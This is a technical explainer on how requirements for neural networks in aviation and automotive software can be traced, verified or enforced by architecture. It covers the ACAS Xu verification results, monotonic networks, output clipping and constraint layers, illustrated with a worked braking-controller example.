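# Neural network requirements enforced by architecture: building them in, tracing them and checking them

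## What it means to trace a requirement to a neural network

Requirements traceability means recording, for each requirement on a piece of software, which part of the design, code or tests addresses it. Developers of flight, space and automotive software have to keep such records, and safety assessors work from them. The practice works poorly for neural networks. A person writes the code that runs a network, but most of the network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set by an automatic procedure, and engineers have no accepted way to attach a requirement to one of those numbers. They can still meet some requirements through the parts they design by hand: the layout of the network, its last layer and the fixed code around it. Examples include an upper limit on the output and a rule that the output must never fall when a certain input rises.

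### Traces and levels of requirement

A trace is a recorded link between a requirement and the design element, code or test that addresses it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives the example of a function with the tag of its requirement, REQ_123, in a comment directly above it. To add the tag, an engineer has to look at both the requirement and the function and think about why the function exists. An assessor can later check that reasoning, although the tag does not prove that the function is correct.

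A high-level requirement, written before anyone has chosen the software's internal design, states what the software must do, such as "the software shall warn of aircraft on a collision course." Engineers then divide the function into smaller functions, decide how these exchange data, and write a more exact requirement for each, until they reach low-level requirements. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, a requirement is low-level when a programmer can write source code from it without further information. An example is "the range check shall return true when the measured distance is below 12,000 feet." Dividing the function and refining the requirements go together, because nobody can write a requirement for a part before deciding that the part will exist, and much of the difficulty with neural networks starts with this dependence.

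A derived requirement comes from a design choice and has no parent requirement. For example, a team that splits its software between two processors needs a rule for how the two exchange data. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, explains that DO-178C requires developers to pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A design choice can create a hazard that whoever wrote the original requirements had no reason to consider.

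Reviewers want to follow the links in both directions. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires two-way links for its Class A, B and C software between requirements and design, design and code, requirements and tests, and requirements and system hazards. A reviewer who reads forwards and finds a requirement with no code has probably found something the developers forgot. A reviewer who reads backwards may find code with no requirement, which NASA calls an "orphan". The team then has to decide whether the code is necessary and, if it is, write the missing requirement. Orphans matter for safety because tests that engineers derive from the requirements will not target them. Engineers can also use the links to find which code and tests to revisit when a requirement changes.

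### What a neural network consists of

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Inputs of 5 and 3 give 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Activation functions let a stack of layers approximate very complicated relationships, because without them the stack would amount to a single weighted sum.

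People choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between them and the activation functions. Training sets the weights and biases. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In the systems discussed here, the weights then stay fixed while the network processes new inputs, a phase called inference.

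*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that determine a network's output: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the inference code and the input. If training and inference are both deterministic, only the input varies in service and the same input always gives the same output, so randomness does not explain why the network is hard to trace.

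### Why the links stop at the weights

In handwritten code, a line that compares the measured distance with 12,000 would implement the 12,000-foot requirement. An assessor can find the line, read it and see the tag above it. A network that does the same job may well change its output at about 12,000 feet, but no single weight represents that distance. The change comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights produce everything else the network does.

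Tracing a weight back to a requirement is no easier. Suppose a reviewer asks which requirement justifies a weight of −0.37 in the third layer. Training produced that value because it helped lower the error over the whole set of examples, so the weight can only be traced to the network's entire function. DO-178 relies on tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, and Gariel and colleagues conclude that this process fails when the functionality is contained in a large set of parameters. Without that tracing, the search for unrequested behaviour fails too. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) judged it "practically infeasible" to identify derived requirements in the networks they had trained.

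Aravantinos and Diehl, then at the Munich research institute fortiss, attributed the problem to the kind of function that people give to networks. To refine a high-level requirement into low-level ones, engineers must break the function into smaller functions. If they could do that, they could also program the smaller functions by hand and would have little need for a network. They use networks where such attempts have failed. In computer vision, the standard example, trained networks outperformed image-processing methods that engineers had designed by hand over decades, and they did so with decompositions that no engineer had specified. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements generally cannot exist for such functions, so there is nothing to trace the high-level requirement to.

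They considered having the training software automatically link each weight to the examples that influenced it most, but a reviewer who cannot interpret a neuron gains little from a list of the images that shaped it. They proposed instead to trace things that people can read, starting with the training data. A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban setting" is too broad to justify any particular image, so they added a more detailed description of the setting between the requirement and the images, with entries such as "one-way street" and "roundabout", and traced each image to an entry. The description is too coarse to justify any of the images if too many share one entry, and too fine for a dataset ever to cover if entries have hardly any images.

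Aravantinos and Diehl also proposed tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers arrive at an architecture by trial and error, and they can usually justify a version only by showing that it did better than the one before. Each version would therefore link to its predecessor and include both versions' scores on an agreed metric. They conceded that a developer could cheat by presenting the last trial as the first.

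The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and its authors included the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer praised tracing versions and scores but objected that links between requirements and training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The objection is sound and also applies to tracing decisions. Such records show how a network was developed, which helps when something goes wrong, but an assessor also needs to know how the network will behave on untested inputs.

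That was the position in 2018, and the aviation industry still describes the problem in much the same words. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European Rotorcraft Forum, September 2025), written on behalf of two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, says that people cannot interpret the weights of deep networks, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. It adds that a customary check on ordinary software also fails for networks. Developers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which exposes code that no test reaches, but a single test case can exercise an entire network and score 100%.

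### The ACAS Xu networks

The 2018 argument assumes that people use networks only where they cannot write the function down. That is often true of vision, but ACAS Xu is one exception. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed this system to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft, and it began as a set of lookup tables. The tables take up about 2 gigabytes, and 45 small networks can replace them in about 3 megabytes, according to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. The tables already define the function completely, and engineers use networks to save memory. Even so, nobody can trace the weights. At four bytes a number, 3 megabytes has room for up to about 17,000 weights and biases in each network, and none of them corresponds to an entry in the tables.

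Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for each advisory: Clear-of-Conflict, which means do nothing, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In the version that MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes, the system chooses the advisory with the highest score. There are 45 networks because the designers split the problem by nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and by the five possible previous advisories.

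MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, includes a worked requirements exercise for these networks in its R2026a release. *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* starts with three architectural requirements and links each to a line of the function that loads and converts the networks. The requirement for one network per combination of time value and previous advisory is linked to line 21. The requirement for five inputs per network is linked to line 111, which prepares an input layer of size five, and the requirement for five outputs is linked to line 105, which prepares the final layer. A short test then checks that the last layer of every network has size five. Tracing these requirements works as it would for any other software.

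The behavioural requirements are ten properties from VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that prove facts about neural networks. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 requirements. None of them has a line of code to link to. The requirements tool separately tracks whether the design implements a requirement and whether a test has shown that the requirement holds. MathWorks marks all 186 as implemented by what it calls justification, on the grounds that the networks are deep and large enough to be capable of satisfying the properties.

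The second entry comes from post-training verification, which uses a solver to prove a property of one particular trained network. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides the relevant input region into boxes and tries to prove that the network's answer is constant and correct throughout each box. If a proof fails, it searches for a counterexample and then splits the box into smaller ones, up to a set number of rounds.

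| Property | Requirement in short | Networks | Verified | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: Clear-of-Conflict score not below −1500 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Same situation: Clear-of-Conflict never has the lowest score | 45 | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no Clear-of-Conflict | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: no Clear-of-Conflict | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
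| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One stated advisory throughout a stated region | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after Weak Left: only Clear-of-Conflict or Weak Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 186 | 137 | 47 | 2 |

The counts can vary slightly between runs because the search for counterexamples involves chance, but anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network. MathWorks prints one for property 2, using the network for a previous advisory of Clear-of-Conflict and one second until loss of vertical separation. The intruder is 55,950 feet away, 0.1186 radians to the left of straight ahead, on a relative heading of −1.413 radians. One's own aircraft flies at 1,185 feet per second and the intruder at 41.12. The network's scores are −1.0180 for Clear-of-Conflict, −0.7554 for Weak Left, −0.7284 for Weak Right,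 −1.0127 for Strong Left and −0.6766 for Strong Right. The requirement fails because Clear-of-Conflict ranks last, about 0.005 below Strong Left.

The network is not necessarily dangerous at this point. The winning advisory is Strong Right, and an aircraft closing at that speed on an intruder slightly to its left would cover the distance in about 47 seconds, so a turn to the right is not absurd. The failures of properties 3 and 4 raise a similar doubt. Both occur in the three networks for a previous advisory of Clear-of-Conflict and 60, 80 or 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, where doing nothing for the moment may be good advice. MathWorks notes that an earlier study by Guy Katz and colleagues had applied the first four properties to only some of the networks. With ordinary code, an engineer would settle whether the requirement or the program was at fault by reading the lines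 behind the trace, but a neural network has no such lines.

A verified property can also cover far less than its wording suggests. As worded, property 6 requires Clear-of-Conflict whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away. The solver checked distances from 12,000 feet, but only for intruders whose relative heading lies within 0.005 radians of directly opposite, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the possible headings.

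The justification is true but carries almost no information. A network's size shows that some setting of the weights might satisfy a property, but not that training found one, and the same justification is given for the 137 requirements that hold and the 47 that do not. MathWorks does not hide this. Its tool keeps the verification result in a separate column, and the company says it expects some tests to fail. But a reviewer who follows the link from a behavioural requirement finds a remark about capacity, whereas the links from the other three requirements each lead to a line of code.

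### Structural guarantees

Each ACAS Xu network returns five scores because its last layer has five outputs, and it would still return five if its weights were random. This is a structural guarantee, a property that holds for every input because of how engineers built the network or the code around it, whatever weights training produced. Property 1, by contrast, depends on the weights. The solver proved it for all 45 networks and for every input in the stated region, but only with the weights the networks had at the time. If the developers retrain a network, they have to run the solver again, and it may find a violation.

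Architecture can sometimes enforce a requirement on behaviour that would otherwise depend on training. Property 7 forbids strong turns when loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away, and the network it applies to violates it. A few fixed lines of code after that network could rank the two strong turns below the other three options in that situation. The property would then hold for any weights, the requirement's tag could sit directly above those lines, and a reviewer could confirm the link by reading them. The choice between Clear-of-Conflict and the two weak turns would still depend on what the network had learned, so that advice would be no better.

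The three requirements that MathWorks traced to code specify the number of networks and the format of their inputs and outputs, but not their behaviour. A set of 45 networks that advised every aircraft to turn towards its neighbour would satisfy all three. The important questions for a safety assessment are how many behavioural requirements engineers can also trace, and how much accuracy they lose and effort they spend on each one.

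## Choosing which requirements to build into the structure

Engineers usually know some requirements before they train a network, but a network trained in the ordinary way often fails to meet them. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes two cases. In the first, six video models labelled road users and traffic lights in driving footage. Researchers had written 243 rules for the labels, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once. Whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose, at least 89% of the predictions broke a rule. In the second, neural networks estimated each patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. That risk cannot fall as the period gets longer, yet for over 99% of patients the estimates fell at least once. This could happen because a separate model produced each estimate. A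 single network that added a non-negative amount for each further year would never produce a falling estimate.

Many requirements do not allow such a simple remedy, so a team has to sort its requirements before it chooses an architecture.

### A braking controller

Consider a small controller that brakes a car for an object ahead. It receives the gap d in metres, the closing speed v in metres per second (positive when the gap is shrinking) and the lateral offset y in metres, which is the object's distance to the left or right of the car's path. It returns the braking a in m/s². A first version has two hidden units and ignores y:

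h1 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v + 2)

h2 = max(0, −0.3d + 0.1v + 4)

a = h1 + 0.5·h2

At d = 20 and v = 10, h1 is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. The sum for h2 is −6 + 1 + 4 = −1, which becomes 0, so a = 2. At d = 10 and v = 10, h1 is 3 and h2 is 2, so a = 3 + 1 = 4. The controller has six requirements:

| | Requirement | Does the first version meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a lies between 0 and 8 | No: a = 10.25 at d = 5, v = 30 |
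| R2 | a never falls when d shrinks or v rises | Yes |
| R3 | a is the same for y and −y | Yes, because it ignores y |
| R4 | a is at least 6 when d is below 5 and v is above 0 | No: a = 3.25 at d = 4, v = 1 |
| R5 | a changes by at most 0.5 per metre of gap | Yes: by at most 0.25 |
| R6 | The car avoids collisions without needless braking | The formulas cannot settle this |

### Four questions

A requirement is a candidate for the structure if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

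1. Can engineers state it in the quantities the network receives and returns?
2. Must it hold for every input, and not only on average?
3. Is it true of the world across the whole operating range?
4. Does anyone know a construction that enforces it?

"Detect pedestrians" is a poor candidate for building into the structure because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A camera network receives an array of pixel values and returns yes or no, so engineers would have to specify which arrays show a pedestrian. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, tries a list of body parts: two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and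 upright. Engineers can write that list in formal logic, but the formula contains "leg" and "torso", which nobody can define in terms of pixels either. The white paper concludes that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification.

Real requirements often mix the two kinds of quantity. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, requires the recognition component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports a time to collision below 4 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed (2 seconds at d = 20 and v = 10), so engineers can write that condition in code, but they can't do so for "identify pedestrians" or "valid scenarios".

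Even when people cannot specify a function in full, they can state some of its properties. The 2018 study calls these partial specifications. One of its examples, which refers only to pixels and the detector's answers, is that moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right must not change the answer. The study proposes that developers choose a type of model that "intrinsically supports" such a specification, provided this does not conflict with choosing the most interpretable model that can do the job. It also suggests replacing a requirement that nobody can specify with a stricter one that somebody can. For obstacle avoidance, it may be enough to tell objects from empty space. R4 takes this approach by requiring hard braking for anything closer than 5 metres, whatever the object is.

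The second question rules out requirements about rates. Whether a car brakes for 99.9% of real hazards depends on how often each kind of hazard occurs, which the network's structure does not affect. R6 fails this question as well as the first, since "needless" has no definition in terms of d, v, y and a.

Answering the third question takes knowledge of the world, and plausible limits can be wrong. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests filtering out false detections by assuming that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, while the 2018 study uses 8 feet. The lower limit would have excluded Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall. R4 can also be wrong. It would require near-emergency braking from a car 4.9 metres behind another and closing at 0.1 m/s, even though the two are 49 seconds from touching. R4 is therefore reasonable only if the operating range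 excludes queues and parking, for example because the controller works only above 30 km/h. R3 assumes that the two sides of the road are alike, which engineers would have to justify if one side is a pavement and the other an oncoming lane. These checks matter more for a built-in requirement because training data cannot correct a false one.

On the fourth question, R1 to R5 all have known constructions, ranging from a limit on the last layer to a fixed rule applied after the network. R6 has no known construction, so the team has to address it through training, testing and the design of the rest of the car.

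### Where a guarantee can rest

A guarantee can rest on the computation graph (the sequence of operations that turns inputs into an output), on a condition the weights must satisfy, or on a solver's proof about one trained network. The choice affects the reviewer's work and the effort required for every later change.

| The guarantee rests on | Example | What a reviewer inspects | What the team redoes after retraining |
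|---|---|---|---|
| The computation graph | R1, through a last step that replaces any value above 8 with 8 and any value below 0 with 0 | The step itself, in the code or the exported graph | Nothing, beyond confirming that the step is still there |
| A weight condition | R2, through the signs of the weights | A short argument, and the result of a script that reads the stored weights | The script's check |
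| A solver's proof | R2, for a network whose weights have mixed signs | The property and input range given to the solver, the solver itself, and the identity of the file it analysed | The whole proof, which may fail |

The first version of the controller meets R2 through the signs of its weights. Both weights on the gap d are negative, both weights on the closing speed v are positive, and both weights from the units to the output are positive. ReLU never reverses the direction of a change, so a smaller gap or a higher closing speed can only increase the braking or leave it unchanged. A reviewer can confirm this by checking the signs of these six weights.

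The same idea can also be implemented so that the guarantee depends only on the graph. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses layers that take the absolute value of every weight as part of the calculation, so the output never falls when an input rises, whatever weights the file contains. If a team took the absolute values before export and deployed ordinary layers, the guarantee would depend on the stored weights, and somebody would have to check them.

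Checking monotonicity is much harder for an arbitrary trained network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. A single pair of inputs can prove that a network is not monotonic, but no known method can quickly rule out all such pairs for every network. Wurm therefore considers monotonic architectures a reasonable response, because they replace this search with a "syntactic invariant", a property that a reader can confirm from the network's form.

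Structure can also reduce the computation needed for other proofs. Because the first version is monotonic, its extreme values over a range of inputs lie at two opposite corners. For gaps of 10 to 20 metres and closing speeds of 5 to 10 m/s, the highest braking is 4, at d = 10 and v = 10, and the lowest is 1, at d = 20 and v = 5. Fingerhut and colleagues extend this to functions that both rise and fall by subtracting one monotonic network from another. Two evaluations of each part still give valid bounds, although they may be loose. In their example, for a function whose true range is 0 to 1, one choice of parts gives bounds of −2 to 2 and another gives −1 to 1. They therefore train the network to keep the bounds tight as well as to fit the data. Accuracy fell slightly on most of their benchmarks. For a three-layer model of a pendulum, the R² score, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell from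 0.994 to 0.988.

### Penalties during training

A common alternative is to add a penalty to the loss function. For R2, the training program could measure at sample points how a changes with d, and add a penalty wherever braking falls as the gap shrinks. This usually reduces violations but doesn't guarantee that there are none. Training minimizes the sum of the penalty and the error on the data, so it may produce a network that breaks the requirement slightly but fits the data better.

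A penalty of zero does not prove that the network meets the requirement, because the program measures violations only at the sample points. If it checks gaps of 10, 15 and 20 metres, it could miss braking that falls as the gap shrinks from 13 to 12. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports penalties that fell to zero while violations remained between the points. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) also notes that penalising violations in training does not guarantee that the network will respect a constraint in use, and it enforces constraints in a layer instead.

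Plots can fail to reveal that a network violates a requirement. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on criminal records with a monotonicity penalty. For one person's data, the predicted risk was monotonic when they varied each of the four relevant features on its own, but they found a violation when they varied the features together.

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) used a solver to find violations, then added them to the training data with corrected labels. Repeating this removed 62% of the violations on test data on average, and all of them in some cases. Even in those cases, violations could still remain on inputs outside the test set.

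### Proving monotonicity after training

Liu and colleagues keep the penalty and add a proof that the trained network is monotonic. In a ReLU network, the slope of the output depends only on which units are active (above zero). Their method represents each unit by a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and a solver searches the whole input range for the worst slope. If that slope has the right sign, the network is monotonic. If not, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten, retrain the network and repeat the check.

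Suppose retraining changes the controller's last line to a = h1 − 0.2·h2. The sign check fails because h2 grows as the gap shrinks and its output weight is negative. The slope with respect to d is −0.1 when only h1 is active and −0.1 + 0.06 = −0.04 when both units are active, both of which are fine. The slope would be +0.06 if only h2 were active, but this never happens for closing speeds of 0 to 30 m/s, because h1 stays active up to d = 20 + 2v and h2 only up to about d = 13.3 + 0.33v. The slope with respect to v is also never negative in this range, so a solver would prove R2.

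A wider input range or further training can invalidate that proof. If the range includes v = −10 (an object pulling away), h1 is zero at every gap while h2 is active below 10 metres, so R2 fails. If another round of training changes −0.2 to −0.4, R2 fails even at v = 10, where shrinking the gap from 10 to 5 metres lowers the braking from 2.2 to 2.1.

In return, the solver accepts many networks that a sign check would reject. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotonic inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. Their networks were modestly more accurate than networks of the same size restricted to non-negative weights, scoring 68.8% against 67.3% on the criminal records and 65.2% against 65.1% on loan defaults.

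Verifying a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took under 4 seconds on a 48-core machine, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches. They split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and prove each block monotonic. If every block passes, the whole network is monotonic, but a monotonic network can contain blocks that are not, and so fail the check. They apply the penalty to every block to make such failures less likely.

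The method in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) avoids this kind of solver and can handle smooth activation functions. It measures the slope at a finite set of points and calculates a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope is 0.2 at some point and cannot change by more than 0.1 per unit of distance, it stays positive within 2 units of that point. If these neighbourhoods cover the whole input range, they prove that the network is monotonic, which a penalty cannot do. However, a slope of exactly zero gives a neighbourhood of zero size, so the method could not certify a controller that correctly applies no braking when the object is far away.

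Sivaraman and colleagues obtain their guarantee by running a solver each time the network makes a prediction. For the controller, the solver would search all situations with the same or a larger gap and the same or a lower closing speed, and return the highest braking that the network gives in any of them. The result is monotonic for any ReLU network, so retraining requires no new proof, and the guarantee depends on the fixed code and the solver. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, the search slowed each prediction by up to a few seconds, whereas finding the worst violation anywhere in the network took 48 minutes. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a loan decision, but at d = 20 and v = 10 the controller has 2 seconds before impact.

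### Where SMiLE's guarantee rests

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) combines a fixed structure with a solver's proof. Its network has a large, unrestricted backbone that produces a short list of numbers, a step that clips each number between a lower and an upper limit, and a simple last layer that turns the clipped numbers into an output. Two small trained models calculate the limits from the backbone's input.

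The clipping step is part of the computation graph and keeps the numbers within limits chosen by training, but it does not make the network monotonic. A solver checks for monotonicity by searching for two inputs that violate it. The solver ignores the backbone and allows any numbers within the limits, so if it proves that no violation exists, the property holds whatever the backbone calculates. The guarantee covers a stated range of inputs and depends on both the clipping step and a proof about the trained weights of the two small models and the last layer. A team could retrain the backbone alone and keep the proof, but it would have to repeat the proof after changing either small model or the last layer. If the solver runs out of time, the team has only an upper bound on the size of the violation. All the models that Francobaldi and colleagues report reached zero violation.

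When a monotonicity check ignores the backbone, the solver may choose the same input twice and pick a different output within the limits each time. If the limits at d = 10 and v = 10 allow any braking between 3.5 and 4.5, the solver can pair 4.5 with 3.5 for identical situations and count this as a violation of R2, although the real network would give the same output both times. It can report zero violation only if the limits allow just one output for each input, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance.

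If a property has a tolerance, the backbone can still influence the output. In a test on handwritten digits, Francobaldi and colleagues required that small changes to the pixels change the network's score by no more than a set amount. By the same reasoning, the backbone can change the score by up to that amount. Accuracy on unaltered images was 98.8% for the smallest pixel changes they tested and 95.9% for the largest, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network. R2 has no tolerance, so a SMiLE controller proved to satisfy it would take its braking values entirely from the two small models and the last layer. The backbone would add computation without affecting those values.

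## Bounding the output and how fast it changes

R1 limits the braking to between 0 and 8 m/s², and the first version of the controller violates it. At d = 2 and v = 30, h1 is −0.2 + 6 + 2 = 7.8 and h2 is −0.6 + 3 + 4 = 6.4, so the network returns 7.8 + 3.2 = 11.0. Adding a step after the last layer can prevent such violations whatever the weights are.

### Clipping and the scaled sigmoid

Clipping replaces the raw output z with

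a = min(8, max(0, z))

Because max(0, z) is never negative, the smaller of max(0, z) and 8 always lies between 0 and 8. Clipping turns 11.0 into 8 and leaves any value already within the limits unchanged.

A scaled sigmoid squeezes the whole number line into the permitted range:

a = 8 / (1 + e^(−z))

Because e^(−z) is always positive, the denominator is always greater than 1, so a lies strictly between 0 and 8. A raw output of −2 gives 0.95, 0 gives 4 and 2 gives 7.05. Engineers can't add the sigmoid to a network trained without it, because when the road is clear the first version returns 0, which the sigmoid would turn into braking at 4 m/s². *TACO* (2025), a neural controller for acrobatic flight, uses a similar function, tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, and then multiplies each of the controller's four outputs by a fixed scale.

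Clipping reaches 0 and 8 exactly, whereas the sigmoid only approaches them and needs a raw output of about ±6.7 to come within 0.01. A controller that ends in a sigmoid therefore always brakes slightly. This hardly matters to the driver, but it would violate a requirement for zero braking when nothing is ahead.

Both steps can also stall training, which adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the error. Suppose the correct braking for an example is 5 and the raw output is 11. Clipping gives 8, an error of 3, and would still give 8 if the raw output were 10.9. The slope is zero, so the example provides no information about which way to move the weights. At the same raw output, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.00013, compared with its maximum of 2 at z = 0, so the weights would barely move.

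An easy way to avoid this problem with clipping is to calculate the error from the raw output during training and clip only when the controller is in service. Clipping in service cannot make the controller less accurate on any example whose correct answer lies between 0 and 8, because it moves an out-of-range output closer to every value in that range.

For either step, a reviewer checks the formula, the constant 8 and its units, and that no later operation rescales the result. This check does not establish whether 8 is the right braking at d = 2 and v = 30. Frequent clipping in service would be a reason to investigate the network.

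### Joint limits and ConstraintNet

Suppose a new version controls the front and back brakes separately, and they contribute f and b to the car's deceleration. The total must not exceed 8, b must not be negative, and b must not exceed f, because a car can spin if its back wheels lock first. Clipping each output to between 0 and 8 would allow f = 6 and b = 5, which add up to 11. The permitted pairs (f, b) form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 4).

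Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, proposed a last layer for such cases, which they called ConstraintNet. The earlier layers return one number per corner. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give

(f, b) = 0.2·(0, 0) + 0.3·(8, 0) + 0.5·(4, 4) = (4.4, 2)

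The triangle is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex shape contains every weighted average of its corners, so the output is always permitted. The same proof covers any convex polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and corners, in any number of dimensions.

With only two corners, 0 and 8, the formula becomes the scaled sigmoid applied to the difference between the two numbers. ConstraintNet therefore has the sigmoid's drawback. Softmax never gives a corner a weight of exactly 1, so the output can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it. The number of corners can also grow quickly. Six outputs with separate upper and lower limits form a box with 64 corners. Brosowsky and colleagues avoid this by treating independent outputs separately, which takes 12 numbers here.

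The corners can differ for every input. Other code calculates them and passes them to the last layer. The earlier layers also receive a description of them, because otherwise the same weights would give a different answer whenever the corners moved, even if the correct answer stayed the same. During training, the program pairs each example with random limits that contain the correct answer, so the network learns to give that answer under many different limits.

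One of the two applications in the paper, which came mainly from engineers at Porsche, resembles the braking controller. It is the part of an adaptive cruise control that keeps a car at a suitable distance behind the vehicle ahead. The network receives the distance, the relative speed and acceleration, and the car's own speed, and returns an acceleration between a_min and a_max. Ordinary code recalculates both limits at each step. For a_min, Brosowsky and colleagues suggest the greatest deceleration that the cruise control standard ISO 15622 allows at the current speed. For a_max, the code assumes the vehicle ahead will keep its present acceleration. It then finds the highest acceleration from which the car could still brake without exceeding limits on deceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) or coming closer than a minimum distance.

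The paper describes this controller as a design and reports no experiments with it. The controller guarantees that the output lies between a_min and a_max. Whether the car avoids a collision depends on the assumption about the vehicle ahead, which fails if that vehicle starts to brake harder. If the gap is already so short that a_max falls below a_min, no acceleration satisfies both limits, but the formula gives no warning. The weighted average still returns a number between the limits, which violates both. A reviewer should therefore spend most of the time on the code that calculates the limits. That code is handwritten, so engineers can trace it line by line.

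### Projection layers

A projection layer leaves a permitted output alone and replaces any other with the nearest permitted point. If C(x) is the permitted set for input x, the layer solves

y = the point in C(x) that minimizes ‖y − z‖²

where z is the raw output and ‖y − z‖ is the straight-line distance. With one output this is clipping. For the two brakes, the nearest permitted point to (6, 5) is (4.5, 3.5), which removes half of the excess of 3 from each.

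A short formula gives the nearest allowed point for a single linear limit, but generally no such formula exists for several limits at once. One option is to run an optimization solver for every prediction. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) instead uses a formula that may not give the nearest point. It writes the limits as lower and upper bounds on A(x)z, where each row of the matrix A(x) defines one weighted sum of the outputs. The formula moves each out-of-range sum exactly to the limit it violates and leaves the other sums unchanged. For example, the brakes might have two limits, b ≥ 0 and f + b ≤ 8. The raw output (f, b) = (6, 5) satisfies only the first, so HardNet leaves b at 5 and reduces f to 3.

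The answer (3, 5) meets both limits but breaks the rule that b must not exceed f. HardNet cannot include that rule as well, because it requires the rows to be independent, and two outputs allow at most two independent rows. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this restriction by splitting the constraints into smaller groups and projecting onto those, and its guarantee also covers redundant constraints.

In the first of three tests of HardNet, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 to approximate a function that had to avoid certain regions between −2 and 2. An ordinary network broke the limits by up to 3.16 and a network trained with penalties by up to 3.70, mostly outside the range of the training data. HardNet never broke them, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary network. But HardNet took 0.88 milliseconds to process the test set, instead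 of 0.14.

In the second task, the networks had to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet's answers satisfied every equation and inequality, and came within about 1.3% of a conventional optimizer's objective value. HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the optimizer.

The third task, steering a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, shows what the guarantee can cost:

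| Method | Average cost of the route | Largest violation | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms |
| Network trained with penalties | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms |
| Solver correcting a simple controller at each step | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

The penalty-trained network's routes had a 7% lower objective value than HardNet's, where lower is better, but they broke the safety limits. Among the methods that kept to the limits, HardNet had a far lower objective value and was far faster. In principle, the HardNet layer need not reduce accuracy. Min and Azizan proved that if ordinary networks can approximate a function as closely as desired, and the function obeys the limits, networks with the layer can too.

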